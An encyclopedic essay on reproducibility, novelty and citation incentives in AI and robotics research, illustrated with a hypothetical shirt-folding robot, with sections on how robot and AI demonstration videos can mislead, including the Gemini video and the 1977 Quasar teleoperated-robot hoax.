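# Reproducibility and novelty in AI and robotics research: demonstrations, citations and lasting usefulness

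## What reproducibility, novelty and citations mean in AI and robotics

In AI and robotics research, a result is reproducible if people who were not involved in producing it can obtain it again. Its novelty is what it adds to earlier work, and a citation is a reference to it in a later publication. Conferences, journals, employers and funders routinely look for novelty and citations, but they seldom ask whether another team has reproduced the result. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

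In an invented example, a university laboratory builds a robot that folds shirts. The group posts a video online of the robot folding a crumpled T-shirt, then posts a paper that reports 18 successes in 20 attempts. A conference accepts the paper, which receives 400 citations over the next five years.

### From film to published paper

Films of robots reach the most people, but a film of a robot folding a shirt shows only that it folded that shirt, on that table, at least once. Viewers cannot tell how many failed attempts were left out, how fast the arms moved, or whether somebody off camera steered them (teleoperation). In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released a film of Willow Garage's PR2 research robot folding a pile of five towels. Popular Science's *Meet the ancestor of Rosie* (2010) noted that the film ran at 50 times normal speed. The conference paper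 on the same work reported 50 successes in 50 attempts at folding a single towel, according to Slashdot's *Berkeley Gets Willow Garage Robot To Fold Towels*.

Companies often publish only a video or a post on their own site, without outside review, though such posts can still include measurements. Gobano Robotics, a French startup, announced in late 2026 that its robot had folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a 99.5 percent success rate, at 68 percent of a human worker's throughput. DeGeurin (2026) reported those figures in *Robots are finally folding towels* and also described Neo, a home robot that attempts chores while a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it.

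A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it, usually on the server arXiv. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is research in a subject the server covers, but they do not referee it. Cole (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that arXiv would ban researchers for a year if they submitted AI-generated "slop". The shirt robot's preprint gives a method and a result, 18 out of 20. Readers can now look for gaps in both, but no one independent has vetted either yet.

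Peer review starts when the group submits the paper to a conference or a journal. Journals matter more in most sciences, but in AI and much of robotics the leading conferences publish full refereed papers, and a place at one of them can count for as much as a journal article. CoRL's *instruction for reviews* describes how the Conference on Robot Learning handled its 2026 submissions. Reviewers, who ideally have at least three first-author papers in major venues, had four weeks to read anonymised manuscripts. Authors could reply in one page, and the conference told reviewers not to ask for new experiments at that stage. The area chairs and programme chairs, who are more senior researchers, made the decisions. Journals accept papers on a rolling schedule, as NeurIPS (2026) noted when it announced that 88 journal papers would appear at its own conference.

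Reviewers normally judge a paper by its text, figures and any accompanying video, without running the robot. They also have a lot to read. Submissions to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes the difficulty of finding enough reviewers. Acceptance therefore shows that a few people with relevant experience found the shirt paper sound and interesting as a document.

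### What reviewers mean by novelty

CoRL evaluates papers on the significance and novelty of their results. Reviewers may credit a result for how objectively the authors established it "and/or" for its potential impact. Read literally, this means a promising folding method with thin evidence could still be accepted.

The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines have four headings. Quality covers whether the work is sound and the evidence supports the claims. Significance covers whether others are likely to use the work or build on it. Originality does not require a new method, since the guidelines give equal value to fresh insight from evaluating existing methods. Reproducibility comes under clarity, since a superbly written paper is expected to give an expert enough information to reproduce the results.

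The shirt group could claim originality for a new gripper or training method, or for starting from a crumpled heap where earlier robots started from a flat shirt. A second laboratory that followed the paper and also folded 18 of 20 would have a harder time claiming originality, because it would have confirmed what readers already believed. If its robot failed, the laboratory could submit the failure as a negative result, a category that NeurIPS recognises. The guidelines ask that such a result contradict a widely held understanding and rest on deeper analysis, so an unremarkable failure to fold shirts would probably not qualify.

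In robotics, the novelty is often the working machine itself. *Robotics and the art of science*, a 2019 editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, noted that papers frequently report a robot accomplishing a task in a proof-of-concept demonstration. It described a working demonstration as usually a noteworthy achievement, but questioned how anyone could meaningfully compare it with related work. It also cited Signe Redfield's view that the push for physical prototypes comes partly from funders' pressure for real-world solutions.

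### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

A team repeats an experiment when it runs the experiment again under the same conditions, for example when the shirt group folds another 20 shirts on its own robot the following week. In a reproduction, an independent team obtains the same result from the paper's description, code or data. In a replication, a team tests the same claim with new data, new hardware or a new setting, such as another make of arm or a hospital laundry.

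Researchers do not use these terms consistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used to define "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced the swap, which brought computing into line with other sciences. Its "reproduced" badge now requires a different team using the same setup, and its "replicated" badge requires a different team using a different setup. According to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), the US National Academies define reproducibility as involving the original data and code, and replicability as involving new data. *Operationalising reproducibility in soft robotics* (2026), a perspective article from the Australian research agency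 CSIRO, treats the two words as synonyms.

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, compared more than a dozen such definitions and then offered one of his own, which also makes no distinction between the words. For Gundersen, an experiment is reproducible if an independent team, working from whatever documentation the first team has shared, can carry it out and reach the same conclusions. The test is whether the conclusions agree, and they can agree to different degrees:

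- An experiment is *outcome reproducible* if the second team gets the same raw outcome. For the shirt robot that would mean success and failure on exactly the same attempts, which is hardly to be expected of a physical machine.
- It is *analysis reproducible* if the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion. The second team folds 17 shirts out of 20, calculates a success rate as the first team did, and also concludes that the robot beats the older method.
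- It is *interpretation reproducible* if even the analysis differs. The second team grades the neatness of each fold instead of counting successes, and still concludes that the robot beats the older method.

Gundersen also argues that running the same experiment again makes people surer of its conclusion but adds no evidence for the wider hypothesis behind it. If the shirt group believes that robots learn to handle cloth best by copying people, a second laboratory's result of 17 out of 20 supports the success rate but not that belief. Testing the belief takes a different experiment.

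### Four levels of shared material

An independent team can follow only what the original researchers share. Gundersen sorts reproductions into four types according to the shared material the team uses.

| Type | Material shared | What the second team does in the shirt example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Report only | Writes its own control software from the paper and records its own training examples |
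| R2 Code | Report and code | Runs the group's software, trained on its own recordings |
| R3 Data | Report and data | Writes its own software and trains it on the group's recordings |
| R4 Experiment | Report, code and data | Runs the group's software, trained on the group's recordings |

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) describes attempts to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers and finds that reproduction is more likely to succeed when researchers share more material. A written report alone often omits important details. Gundersen cites a team that tried to match the results of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that play board games at a superhuman level, and found several details missing from the first paper.

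Reproducing a result with less of the original material, however, is stronger evidence for it. If a team gets the shirt result from the text alone, with its own code and recordings, the result does not depend on a quirk of the original software or data. Gundersen sees little if any value in rerunning the original code on the same data and hardware, because only the person running it has changed.

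For a robot, even R4 is incomplete, because the arms, grippers, cameras, table and shirts are part of the experiment and a second team cannot download them. Unless that team buys the same equipment, it ends up replicating the work even if it meant to reproduce it.

### Why a robot result is harder to repeat

A program that labels photographs can be tested on the same photographs in every laboratory, so two teams can compare scores on a benchmark, a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule. Reruns of the software can still differ because of random starting values or a different chip, but a team can record most of those settings. A robot that handles objects can't be tested on a fixed set of images. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, point out that the same model can produce different outcomes on the same physical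 setup. When the shirt robot grips a sleeve a centimeter too low, the cloth falls differently, and everything the robot sees afterwards changes.

No one can put the scene back exactly as it was, either. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots for particular tasks, says that small differences in object placement, lighting and hardware wear can change a task's difficulty considerably. People also make mistakes. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of control software on a set of low-cost arms, the researchers threw out two trials because someone had reset the scene incorrectly. Operators did not record where they placed the objects, and they decided for themselves when to stop some attempts, which could have affected the failure rates.

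Cloth makes these problems worse. *Instant-Fold* (2026) reports failures caused by an unstable mounting that let the camera's calibration drift, a slipping gripper, one garment too stiff to drape and others that slid on the table. Materials can also change between tests. *Operationalising reproducibility in soft robotics* comes from a CSIRO group in Brisbane that prints robot parts from a plastic whose properties change drastically in ultraviolet light, which is plentiful there.

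A laboratory with a different robot also cannot install a skill like an app, as Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University explains in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026). A fixed arm can reach across a table without risk of falling over, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to make the same reach. The second robot can reuse knowledge of where a shirt's shoulders are likely to be, but it still has to work out the movements for its own body.

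Even the criteria for successfully folding a shirt vary from paper to paper. In *FoldNet++* (2026), human experts judge whether a real garment is neat enough. *WARP-RM* (2026) gives the robot 20 trials, counts any longer than 240 seconds as a failure, and leaves the time people spend resetting the scene out of its hourly throughput. *RoboFolDeX* (2026) adds a neatness grade from 0 to 5, because systems with similar success rates can differ substantially in fold quality and speed. The shirt group's 18 out of 20 might change under any of these rules.

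Chance matters as well. With only 20 attempts, a score of 18 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent, by a standard 95 percent interval. Gläßer and colleagues separate two sources of this uncertainty. Suppose a team tests its robot on K different scenes and makes J attempts at each. The variance of the average score is then

(σ² + B/J) / K

where σ² measures how much the robot's true success rate differs from scene to scene, and B measures the luck between one attempt and the next at the same scene. More attempts per scene shrink only the B term. Imagine a robot that always manages 80 percent of shirts and never manages the rest. If the team tries five shirts 20 times each, the standard error of its score is 18 percentage points. If it tries 100 different shirts once each, the standard error is 4 points, for the same 100 attempts.

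Comparing two robots takes still more work. By the same paper's formula, telling a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time from one that succeeds 80 percent takes about 200 scenes per robot, with one attempt per scene and the usual statistical thresholds. Testing both robots on the same scenes lowers that number, because each scene's difficulty then affects both alike. A second laboratory that folds 15 shirts where the first folded 18 may have found a real problem or had bad luck.

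Some roboticists have tried to make such checks a normal part of publishing. Bonsignorio (2017), in *The importance of research reproducibility in robotics*, welcomed a plan at *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* to add a second stage to peer review. Authors would publish a paper intended to be fully reproducible, and other groups would then publish short reports of their attempts to replicate it. Two years later, according to *Robotics and the art of science*, the magazine had not yet published the first such paper.

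### Citations and what they bring

A citation is an entry in a paper's list of references. Services such as Google Scholar and Scopus collect these lists and count how many include each paper. Their counts differ because they cover different publications.

Some of the shirt paper's 400 citations will come from groups that built on the method or used it as a baseline, the older method against which they measured their own. Others will come from introductions that list recent work on cloth, and a few perhaps from critics. The total counts all of these equally, and it shows that many authors knew of the paper and had some reason to mention it. It doesn't include laboratories that tried the method, failed and published nothing. A count of 400 is also not typical, because a few papers receive a large share of all citations. Researchers measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs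 from 0 (all papers cited equally) to nearly 1 (one paper receives every citation).

Citation counts matter to careers because they are easy to compare. A hiring committee with 200 applicants cannot read all their papers, so it looks at where the papers appeared and, often, at how many citations they have. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, summarizes a career in one number. A researcher has an h-index of 12 if 12 of their papers have at least 12 citations each. Grant panels weigh an applicant's track record, and a grant pays for the students and robots behind the next paper. Several conferences give "test of time" prizes to papers about ten years old, and by then citation counts are some of the easiest evidence to find. Committees vary in the weight they give these numbers, and many also read the papers and ask for references. Publication also helps determine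 who reviews papers. A member of the shirt group with three first-author papers in major venues meets the standard that CoRL prefers in its reviewers, and may soon review another group's paper.

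## Three views of what the field should reward

Reviewers, hiring committees and grant panels could ask the shirt group for different things than they ask for now. Researchers who have published advice on this fall roughly into three camps. The first wants more of the credit to go to results that other teams can check. The second accepts striking results earning most of the credit, as long as researchers share code and data, because users will then find out which results are good. The third worries less about whether the famous results are correct than about how many people work on the same ones. Some authors would fit in more than one camp.

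### Reproducible results first

Fabio Bonsignorio, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, made the case for replicable research in *Replicable and measureable robotics research* (2016), a post on the robotics news site Robohub. He complained that a paper in a reputable journal usually leaves out information another laboratory would need to reproduce the experiments, let alone compare the method with its rivals. He also rejected "proof by video" and the attitude that "it worked once in my lab".

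The post says that researchers struggle to build on each other's work and that companies struggle to use it. Every grant application and business plan has a section on the state of the art, but its writers are often guessing because they can't check the published results. A laundry firm choosing between the shirt robot and a rival would also have to guess if the rival's makers had reported 15 successes out of 20 on a different set of shirts.

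In 2017 Bonsignorio added a third harm, which is that roboticists can't settle their arguments. They disagree about whether robots need soft bodies, and about whether intelligence will come from hand-written rules, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) or having a body that acts in the world. Without reproducible experiments, neither side can produce a result that the other has to accept, and the arguments turn into "literary controversy". Roboticists already knew about the problem in 2008, when a European research network started a group on experimental methods, but *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* didn't publish its first special issue on reproducible research until 2015. The delay suggests that researchers lacked a reason to do the work more than they lacked awareness of the problem.

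Corke, Dayoub and colleagues (2020), in *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?*, make the more ambitious claim that strict testing helps a field progress faster. Computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images, began alongside robotics in the AI laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s. The two fields drifted apart in the 1990s, after roboticists found that a laser sensor from industrial safety barriers measured distances better than cameras then could. By 2020 vision was improving much faster. Corke and colleagues don't think deep learning alone explains the gap. They credit vision's research method, and sum up the difference as "bold numbers versus videos", because vision researchers print the best score in each table in bold while roboticists post videos.

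Corke and colleagues' main example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. From 2010, teams competed every year to recognise the objects in such pictures with the fewest errors. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network called AlexNet improved on earlier scores by an unprecedented amount, and researchers have worked on networks of its kind ever since. Corke and colleagues think this progress required a standard dataset, a fixed measure of success, many capable rivals, and preprints that spread each result immediately. They expect little from a dataset without a competition. Roboticists have released plenty of datasets, perhaps so many that none has become widely used.

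They also question whether most robotics experiments are experiments at all. An experiment tests a hypothesis, and robotics papers rarely state one. The reader learns that "my robot worked", but not how many attempts were made or under what conditions. An evaluation measures a system against an explicit standard, so a researcher can report that one method beat another by a certain percentage.

Corke and colleagues conclude that only simulation allows a repeatable evaluation, because two runs of the same robot soon diverge. They tested ORB-SLAM, a program that works out a camera's position from its pictures, by sending a virtual camera along the same route through a video-game world many times. They varied the time of day and the camera's sideways position and angle. The program's errors followed a complicated pattern that would have been hard to find with a real robot. It is less clear whether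 simulation would work as well for tasks involving shirts, since a simulator that renders sunlight convincingly may still get the drape of a T-shirt wrong. Gläßer and colleagues instead average over many real scenes.

The history of two fields is weak evidence that method made the difference, and Corke and colleagues themselves mention other explanations. Vision research needs free software and some graphics chips. Robotics also needs robots, a safe space and someone who knows how to run the machines, so far fewer people can compete. Vision results were also already earning money in phone cameras and photo search. High benchmark scores can mislead, too. Their paper reports that leading image classifiers lose accuracy, by about 10 to 14 percent, on pictures from outside their benchmark. Corke and colleagues therefore want organisers to update challenges regularly, and they built BenchBot,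 a system that lets researchers elsewhere run code on the team's robots.

A good score also doesn't show why a method works. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that authors often don't identify which part of a system produced the improvement. They also criticize authors for presenting guesses as explanations, using mathematics to impress, and describing narrow tasks with loaded phrases such as "reading comprehension".

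Suppose the shirt group changes its gripper, its camera and its training method together, and its successes rise from 12 to 18 in 20 attempts. An ablation study would remove the changes one at a time to see which mattered. If the group skips it, another laboratory may buy an expensive gripper that made no difference. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a real case from language modelling, in which several published improvements credited to new network designs turned out to come from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

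Lipton and Steinhardt partly blame reviewers, who value technical novelty and so encourage complicated models. They also blame the press and investors. Lipton had met investors drawn to startups by press coverage of their research, and notes that some startups raise money on the basis of a single paper. He and Steinhardt advise reviewers to ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. They want reviewers to prefer a paper with one simple idea and two negative results to one that reaches the same score with three ideas and no ablations, even though the first can look thinner.

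Later work extends the argument to large models. In *Empirical Rigor at Scale*, a talk for Google Research, Sculley argues that evaluation matters more than ever for generative models, where even deciding what counts as a correct answer can be hard. *Position* (2025), one of the opinion papers that machine learning conferences publish under that label, proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers sometimes accept, and even honour, work that is wrong, misleading or possibly fraudulent, and conferences have no official place for a rebuttal. The paper includes a sample rebuttal of work that a leading conference had recently picked for an oral presentation. A laboratory that tried and failed to reproduce the shirt paper's results could report that in such a track.

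### Striking results first

An unedited video of a robot folding a shirt without human control shows that robots can fold shirts. This is true whether the robot succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts or 18, and even if a second laboratory fails to reproduce the result. *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos* (2020) defends videos on these grounds, as a way to show what a robot can now do in the real world that it could not do before. It recommends rules for making them, such as recording all trials and displaying the playback speed. It also credits public robot contests, including RoboCup (robot football) and the Amazon Picking Challenge, with some of the most influential applied work of the preceding decade.

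Striking results also attract people and money. After AlexNet's success, industrial labs and then most of the research world committed to deep learning and spent billions of dollars on salaries and computing. A careful study confirming that an older method worked as described would probably not have had that effect.

People who read drafts of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper gave them a good argument for speed, based on a comparison with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Before each adjustment to the network, engineers estimate its error from a small random sample of the training data instead of all of it. Each adjustment is less accurate but takes much less computation, and the network usually improves sooner. A field that publishes many rough papers may likewise progress faster than one that publishes a few polished ones. The AlexNet paper combined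 several techniques without ablations, and later researchers found that some of them were unnecessary. But the result was so important, and the experiments needed so much computing, that waiting for the ablations might not have been worth it.

Lipton and Steinhardt partly agree, and say nobody should hold back an idea just because it falls short of their standards. But they argue that the checks they want often take only a few extra days, and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful experimental studies.

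A field that publishes rough papers needs some way to discard the wrong ones. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, describes how this can happen without formal replication. He attributes the recent pace of AI to three practices that matured together. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in public challenges with a fixed task, a score and a leaderboard. When all of this is online and takes almost no effort to use, a researcher can run another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho calls the result "frictionless reproducibility".

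Under these conditions, people reproduce results because they want to beat them. A researcher competing for the top of a leaderboard starts by running the current leader's code. If the code doesn't reproduce the reported score, the researcher knows not to build on it. Otherwise, the researcher changes something and posts a better score, and rivals then run the new code. Donoho describes papers in this part of AI as "highly stereotyped press releases" for the data, code and models that come with them. If that is right, it matters little that reviewers never ran the shirt group's software, as long as many other groups soon do.

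Donoho argues that the process stalls if any of the three practices is missing. In the Netflix Prize, which ended in 2009, teams competed for a million dollars on a shared set of film ratings. They did not widely share their code, so others could not build on it. Medical researchers often cannot share patients' records. Where researchers share code and data but have no common task, they don't have much reason to rerun each other's work.

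Running the code can also expose mistakes that better statistics would miss. A confidence interval around the shirt group's 18 out of 20 accounts for luck, but it would not reveal that the group had tuned its software to one brand of T-shirt. Another team with the same robot might discover that in an afternoon by trying other shirts.

Donoho's evidence is mostly historical. Public challenges improved the recognition of faces, fingerprints and voices for decades before deep learning, and Donoho expects they would have produced great progress even if deep learning had never caught on. Computing power and industrial spending also grew enormously over the last of those decades, and history alone can't separate their effects from that of openness.

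The argument also gives only limited support to demonstration films. Donoho warns that a team can win a close competition through random tweaks and luck, and he relies on other researchers to examine the winning method afterwards. They cannot do this if a company posts a film of its robot but keeps the software private. Even with shared software, some friction will remain in reproducing robotics work, since other teams still need the hardware.

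Not everyone agrees that sharing code solves the problem. Raff and Farris (2022) point out that conferences have settled on asking reviewers whether authors attached code, without studying whether this makes research more reproducible. They think the focus on code is misguided and that forcing authors to submit it could do harm. Gundersen also doubts the value of rerunning original code, which weakens the case that sharing it is enough.

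Researchers have to hear of a method before they can try it, and the leading AI conferences accept thousands of papers a year. Many researchers rely on a few people who post links to new preprints on social media, usually within a week of their appearance, before any reviewer has reported on them. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, another conference opinion paper, defend two of these curators, who post on X as AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. They compare the curators to journalists, who make new ideas easier to find, and conclude from their own study that a post from either one increases a paper's citations.

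Nobody can read everything, so without curators, readers may look only at papers from famous laboratories. Weissburg and colleagues still see a danger in relying on a few curators. They want curators to take on the duties of journalists too, and to share work from a wider range of topics, authors and institutions.

### Diverse attention first

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that a field could be harming itself by following so few results, even if every result it follows is sound and reproducible.

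One view is that a breakthrough usually combines existing ideas. For example, a small minority worked on neural networks for decades after most of AI had given up on them. If everyone had joined the majority, nobody would have been ready with AlexNet in 2012. A field that converges completely on its latest winner may therefore run out of the ideas it needs for the next breakthrough. Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer science papers and report that attention has narrowed sharply since 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

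The paper compares this with what happened in Tasmania. After rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia, its people gradually lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing. In formal models, such losses happen because there are few people to learn a skill from. Lu and colleagues argue that the analogy applies to AI, even though its community is enormous and well connected, because ten thousand researchers who share one approach explore fewer than ten thousand directions. The variety of the search can therefore shrink while the number of researchers grows.

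Other authors trace the narrowing to the leaderboards that Corke and Donoho admire. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) is a history of how benchmarks prepared the way for deep learning, based on interviews and computational analyses. They accept that building ever-larger models has produced incredible achievements, but think it has held back work on AI's older weaknesses, including systems that nobody can explain and that use a lot of energy.

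In a third opinion paper labelled *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues borrow the idea of exaptation from biology, where a trait that evolved for one purpose can become decisive for another. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. Similarly, engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and researchers later used them to train neural networks. An idea has to survive until its other use appears. Lotfi and colleagues argue that when benchmark scores are the main way to win credit, ideas that don't improve them have nowhere to survive. They expect this problem to grow as the field asks whether machines can be safe and interpretable as well as intelligent.

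Donoho writes that other network designs, some of them easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have matched AlexNet's score, but nobody entered one in the 2012 contest, so the attention and investment went to AlexNet's descendants. Donoho concludes that the system of open competition mattered more than the particular winner, though somebody who shares Lu's worry could see the same story as showing how one contest can decide what thousands of people work on for a decade.

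The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on normal science, working out the details of a framework their community shares. A field that concentrates on its best idea may therefore just be making efficient use of it. Lu and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a field can pursue its main approach and still keep alternatives alive. They add that neither citations nor reviewers' verdicts reliably identify the work that will start the next cycle, so it is safer to protect a range of ideas than to bet on one. They don't work out how wide that range should be. Most neglected ideas are probably neglected for good reasons, and funding all of them would take money from approaches that already work.

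Lu and colleagues want institutions to discourage concentration and to give researchers who do novel work more say in evaluating papers, and prolific researchers less. Several large conferences have recently done the opposite by requiring authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this policy with 100 scientists, five of them far more productive than the rest. The simulated reviewers favoured work that resembled their own. Accepted papers clustered around a few established tastes faster when reviewing duties were tied more closely to submissions. The team calls this an illustration, not a prediction, because it reduced all research to a two-dimensional map of topics and set the parameters by hand.

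Reproduction studies could concentrate attention even further. If ten laboratories spend a year reproducing the same celebrated result, the literature becomes more trustworthy, but the field explores a little less. A supporter of diverse attention would want at least some of them to check obscure results, or to test the celebrated one in a setting the original paper did not cover.

### Where the three camps agree

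Nobody in these debates wants to ban demonstrations or thinks a film is enough by itself. Defenders of robot videos want film-makers to disclose edits and record failures, and Bonsignorio objects to using films as proof, not to films themselves. Supporters of competition also acknowledge its faults. Corke and colleagues worry that teams will fit their methods to the contest, and Donoho says that competitions do not necessarily produce lasting knowledge.

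Most of the authors also have doubts about current peer review. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote in 2018 that rapid growth was thinning the pool of experienced reviewers, and Lu and colleagues found that reviewers have since become much less confident in their own judgements. The defenders of curators share the concern about narrowness too.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about values. A safety engineer and a startup founder could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much progress to give up for a more reliable literature. But much of the argument depends on facts that researchers can investigate.

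### The factual questions in dispute

1. What does a demonstration show? Those who defend striking results treat an honest film as proof that something is possible. Its value depends on how often editing, selection or a hidden operator explains what viewers see, and on whether viewers can tell.

2. How often can other teams reproduce heavily cited AI results? If they usually succeed, then Donoho's informal sorting seems to work, and extra rules would add little. If they often fail, many people have probably built on results that nobody had checked.

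3. Does the pressure for novelty crowd out reproducible work? Lipton and Steinhardt believe that reviewers' taste for novelty encourages needless complexity. Their critics fear that higher standards would crowd out original ideas. The answer depends partly on whether careful testing really takes a few extra days or, for a robot, several months.

4. How concentrated are citations, and is the concentration growing? Some inequality would arise even if everyone simply cited the best work. To support Lu and colleagues, the evidence has to show that researchers are also trying fewer kinds of ideas.

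5. Does publicity cause citations? Curators may only be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway, in which case they save readers time and do little harm. If their posts themselves bring in citations, the tastes of two people affect who gets hired.

6. Does heavily cited work prove useful? Where researchers cite the code they build on, a high count should indicate that a method works for many people. A high count could also come from fashion or from passing mentions.

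7. Which rules and tests make checking cheaper, and what do they cost? Corke and colleagues recommend competitions and simulation, Donoho recommends open code and data, and the 2025 proposal recommends a track for critiques. Raff and Farris suspect that conferences have adopted rules about code without evidence that they work, and Lu and colleagues warn that a sensible-looking reviewing policy could narrow the field further.

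## What a robot or AI demonstration shows

A film of the shirt robot can mislead viewers even if none of it is faked, because the makers choose what to film, how to film it and which footage to release.

### How a film can mislead

The simplest way to make an unreliable robot look reliable is to film many attempts and show only a successful one, which will look just like a clip of a robot that never fails. Suppose the robot folds a shirt properly in one attempt out of ten. It will fail 30 times in a row with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so a group that films 30 attempts has about a 96 percent chance of at least one good take. In general, a robot with success rate p succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a robot that works 1 percent of the time will probably produce a good take in 300 attempts.

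A long uncut shot is harder to get by repeated attempts than a short one. A robot with a 10 percent success rate would fold five shirts in a row about once in 100,000 tries, but an editor can join five separate successes into what looks like one session. Even without cuts, a robot that folds only half its shirts has a 61 percent chance of folding five in a row at least once in 30 tries.

Sped-up footage, such as the towel film shown at 50 times normal speed, hides how slowly a robot works. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) timed four publicly available control models as each used the same robot arm to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best was about seven times slower per operation than a person steering that arm. Footage of that model played at seven times normal speed would make it look about as fast as the person.

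A cut can also hide a reset. Between attempts, somebody may smooth the shirt, slide it back to the middle of the table or restart the software, and viewers see the robot begin again from a perfect position. In a film about unattended work, a person may have done the difficult part during the cut.

Makers can also rehearse the scene. A robot that replays a fixed series of movements doesn't need to see the shirt if somebody always puts it in the same place. A robot that uses its cameras may have trained for weeks with the same shirt, table and lighting. Sometimes the makers themselves don't know how much relevant training a robot has had. The startup Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model, without being trained on the task, had nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company later found a small amount of relevant training data, which might explain the near-success, according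 to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

In teleoperation, a person sees and decides for the robot. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory, describes a humanoid robot that hugged a speaker on stage when he asked. The audience applauded, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset, just out of their view, was controlling every movement. At a robot race, four engineers worked around one humanoid. Two held up a frame to catch it if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control. The camera operator stayed close to the team but kept only the robot in the picture.

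Software demonstrations can also leave out how a system was used. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new AI model, Gemini, seemed to talk aloud with a person about what the person's hands were doing. When the hands made three gestures in turn, Gemini recognised rock, paper, scissors. Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that its staff had shown the model still frames from the footage and typed their questions. Google's post for developers showed that the model had received the three gestures together, with a hint that they belonged to a game. A note under the video said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but it did not mention the still frames or the typing.

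The answers in Google's 2023 Gemini film came from the model, but the film made the model appear able to follow live events, which Google had not yet demonstrated. Google has since released a version of Gemini that people can talk to while they point a phone camera at things.

### Quasar's household robot

In 1977 a New Jersey company, Quasar Industries, toured American department stores with a robot called Sam Strugglegear or Klatu. Quasar planned to sell household robots for $4,000 each. According to a Stanford University press release (Blakeslee, 1977), the company claimed, among other things, that the robot could vacuum, wash dishes and teach children French. Newsweek, Parade and Newsday had printed the company's claims as fact.

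Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University were among the leaders in speech recognition when friends rang to ask why a department-store robot was so much better at it. On 24 October, four of the scientists went to see the robot in a Pittsburgh store. Their report, *The Carnegie-Mellon University Computer Science Department meets 'The Ultimate Home Appliance'* (Fox and Reid, 1977), describes a five-foot-two "aerosol can on wheels" in the men's department, chatting with the crowd on any subject.

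The visitors covered the robot's faceplate, and it carried on as before. When they blocked its way, its motors kept turning. When one of them put a foot in its path, it pushed against the foot hard enough to have hurt an infant. Its hands were glued shut, and when a customer asked to see it vacuum a carpet, the staff said the batteries were low. The robot had not stopped for obstacles, yet it moved around the room without hitting anything, so the visitors concluded that somebody nearby was steering it.

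About ten feet away they found a man in a blue suit with his hand to his mouth and a wire running from his waist to his shoe. He muttered into his hand whenever the robot talked. They asked him whether many people worked out what he was doing. He said people were usually too busy watching the robot to notice him.

Nobody had yet found out who controlled the robot's movements, so a second group of eight went to that evening's show at a suburban store. They noticed a man at the back with one hand inside an airline flight bag. He said he was a truck driver and became agitated when they asked about the bag. They never saw inside it. But when the man with the microphone told a store official that the visitors wanted to take the robot for a walk, the official whispered to the man with the bag, and a few seconds later the robot set off down the corridor.

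The radio control in the bag is therefore an inference, though a strong one. John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, gave other reasons for disbelief in *Statement on the State of the Art in Robotics* (1978). He wrote that a General Motors employee had sent a similar report from Detroit, and that Quasar called the speech recognition genuine when it could get away with it but admitted the remote control when knowledgeable people pressed. He also thought that a small company might be ahead of a dozen laboratories in one branch of research, but hardly in four or five at once. Quasar's machine could only wave its arms, while an IBM robot could already assemble part of a typewriter.

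Quasar's president, Anthony Reichelt, told Blakeslee that the company had programmed the robot to approximate human behaviour, and Quasar still expected to market one within 18 to 22 months. The researchers hesitated before accusing Quasar in public. *Quasar Industries' Domestic Android robot hoax* recounts an argument over whether they should use the ARPANET, the publicly funded forerunner of the internet, to criticise a private company. Fox and Reid toned down their report before releasing it. Marvin Minsky of MIT argued that scientists have a duty to expose hoaxes in their field, and McCarthy came to agree.

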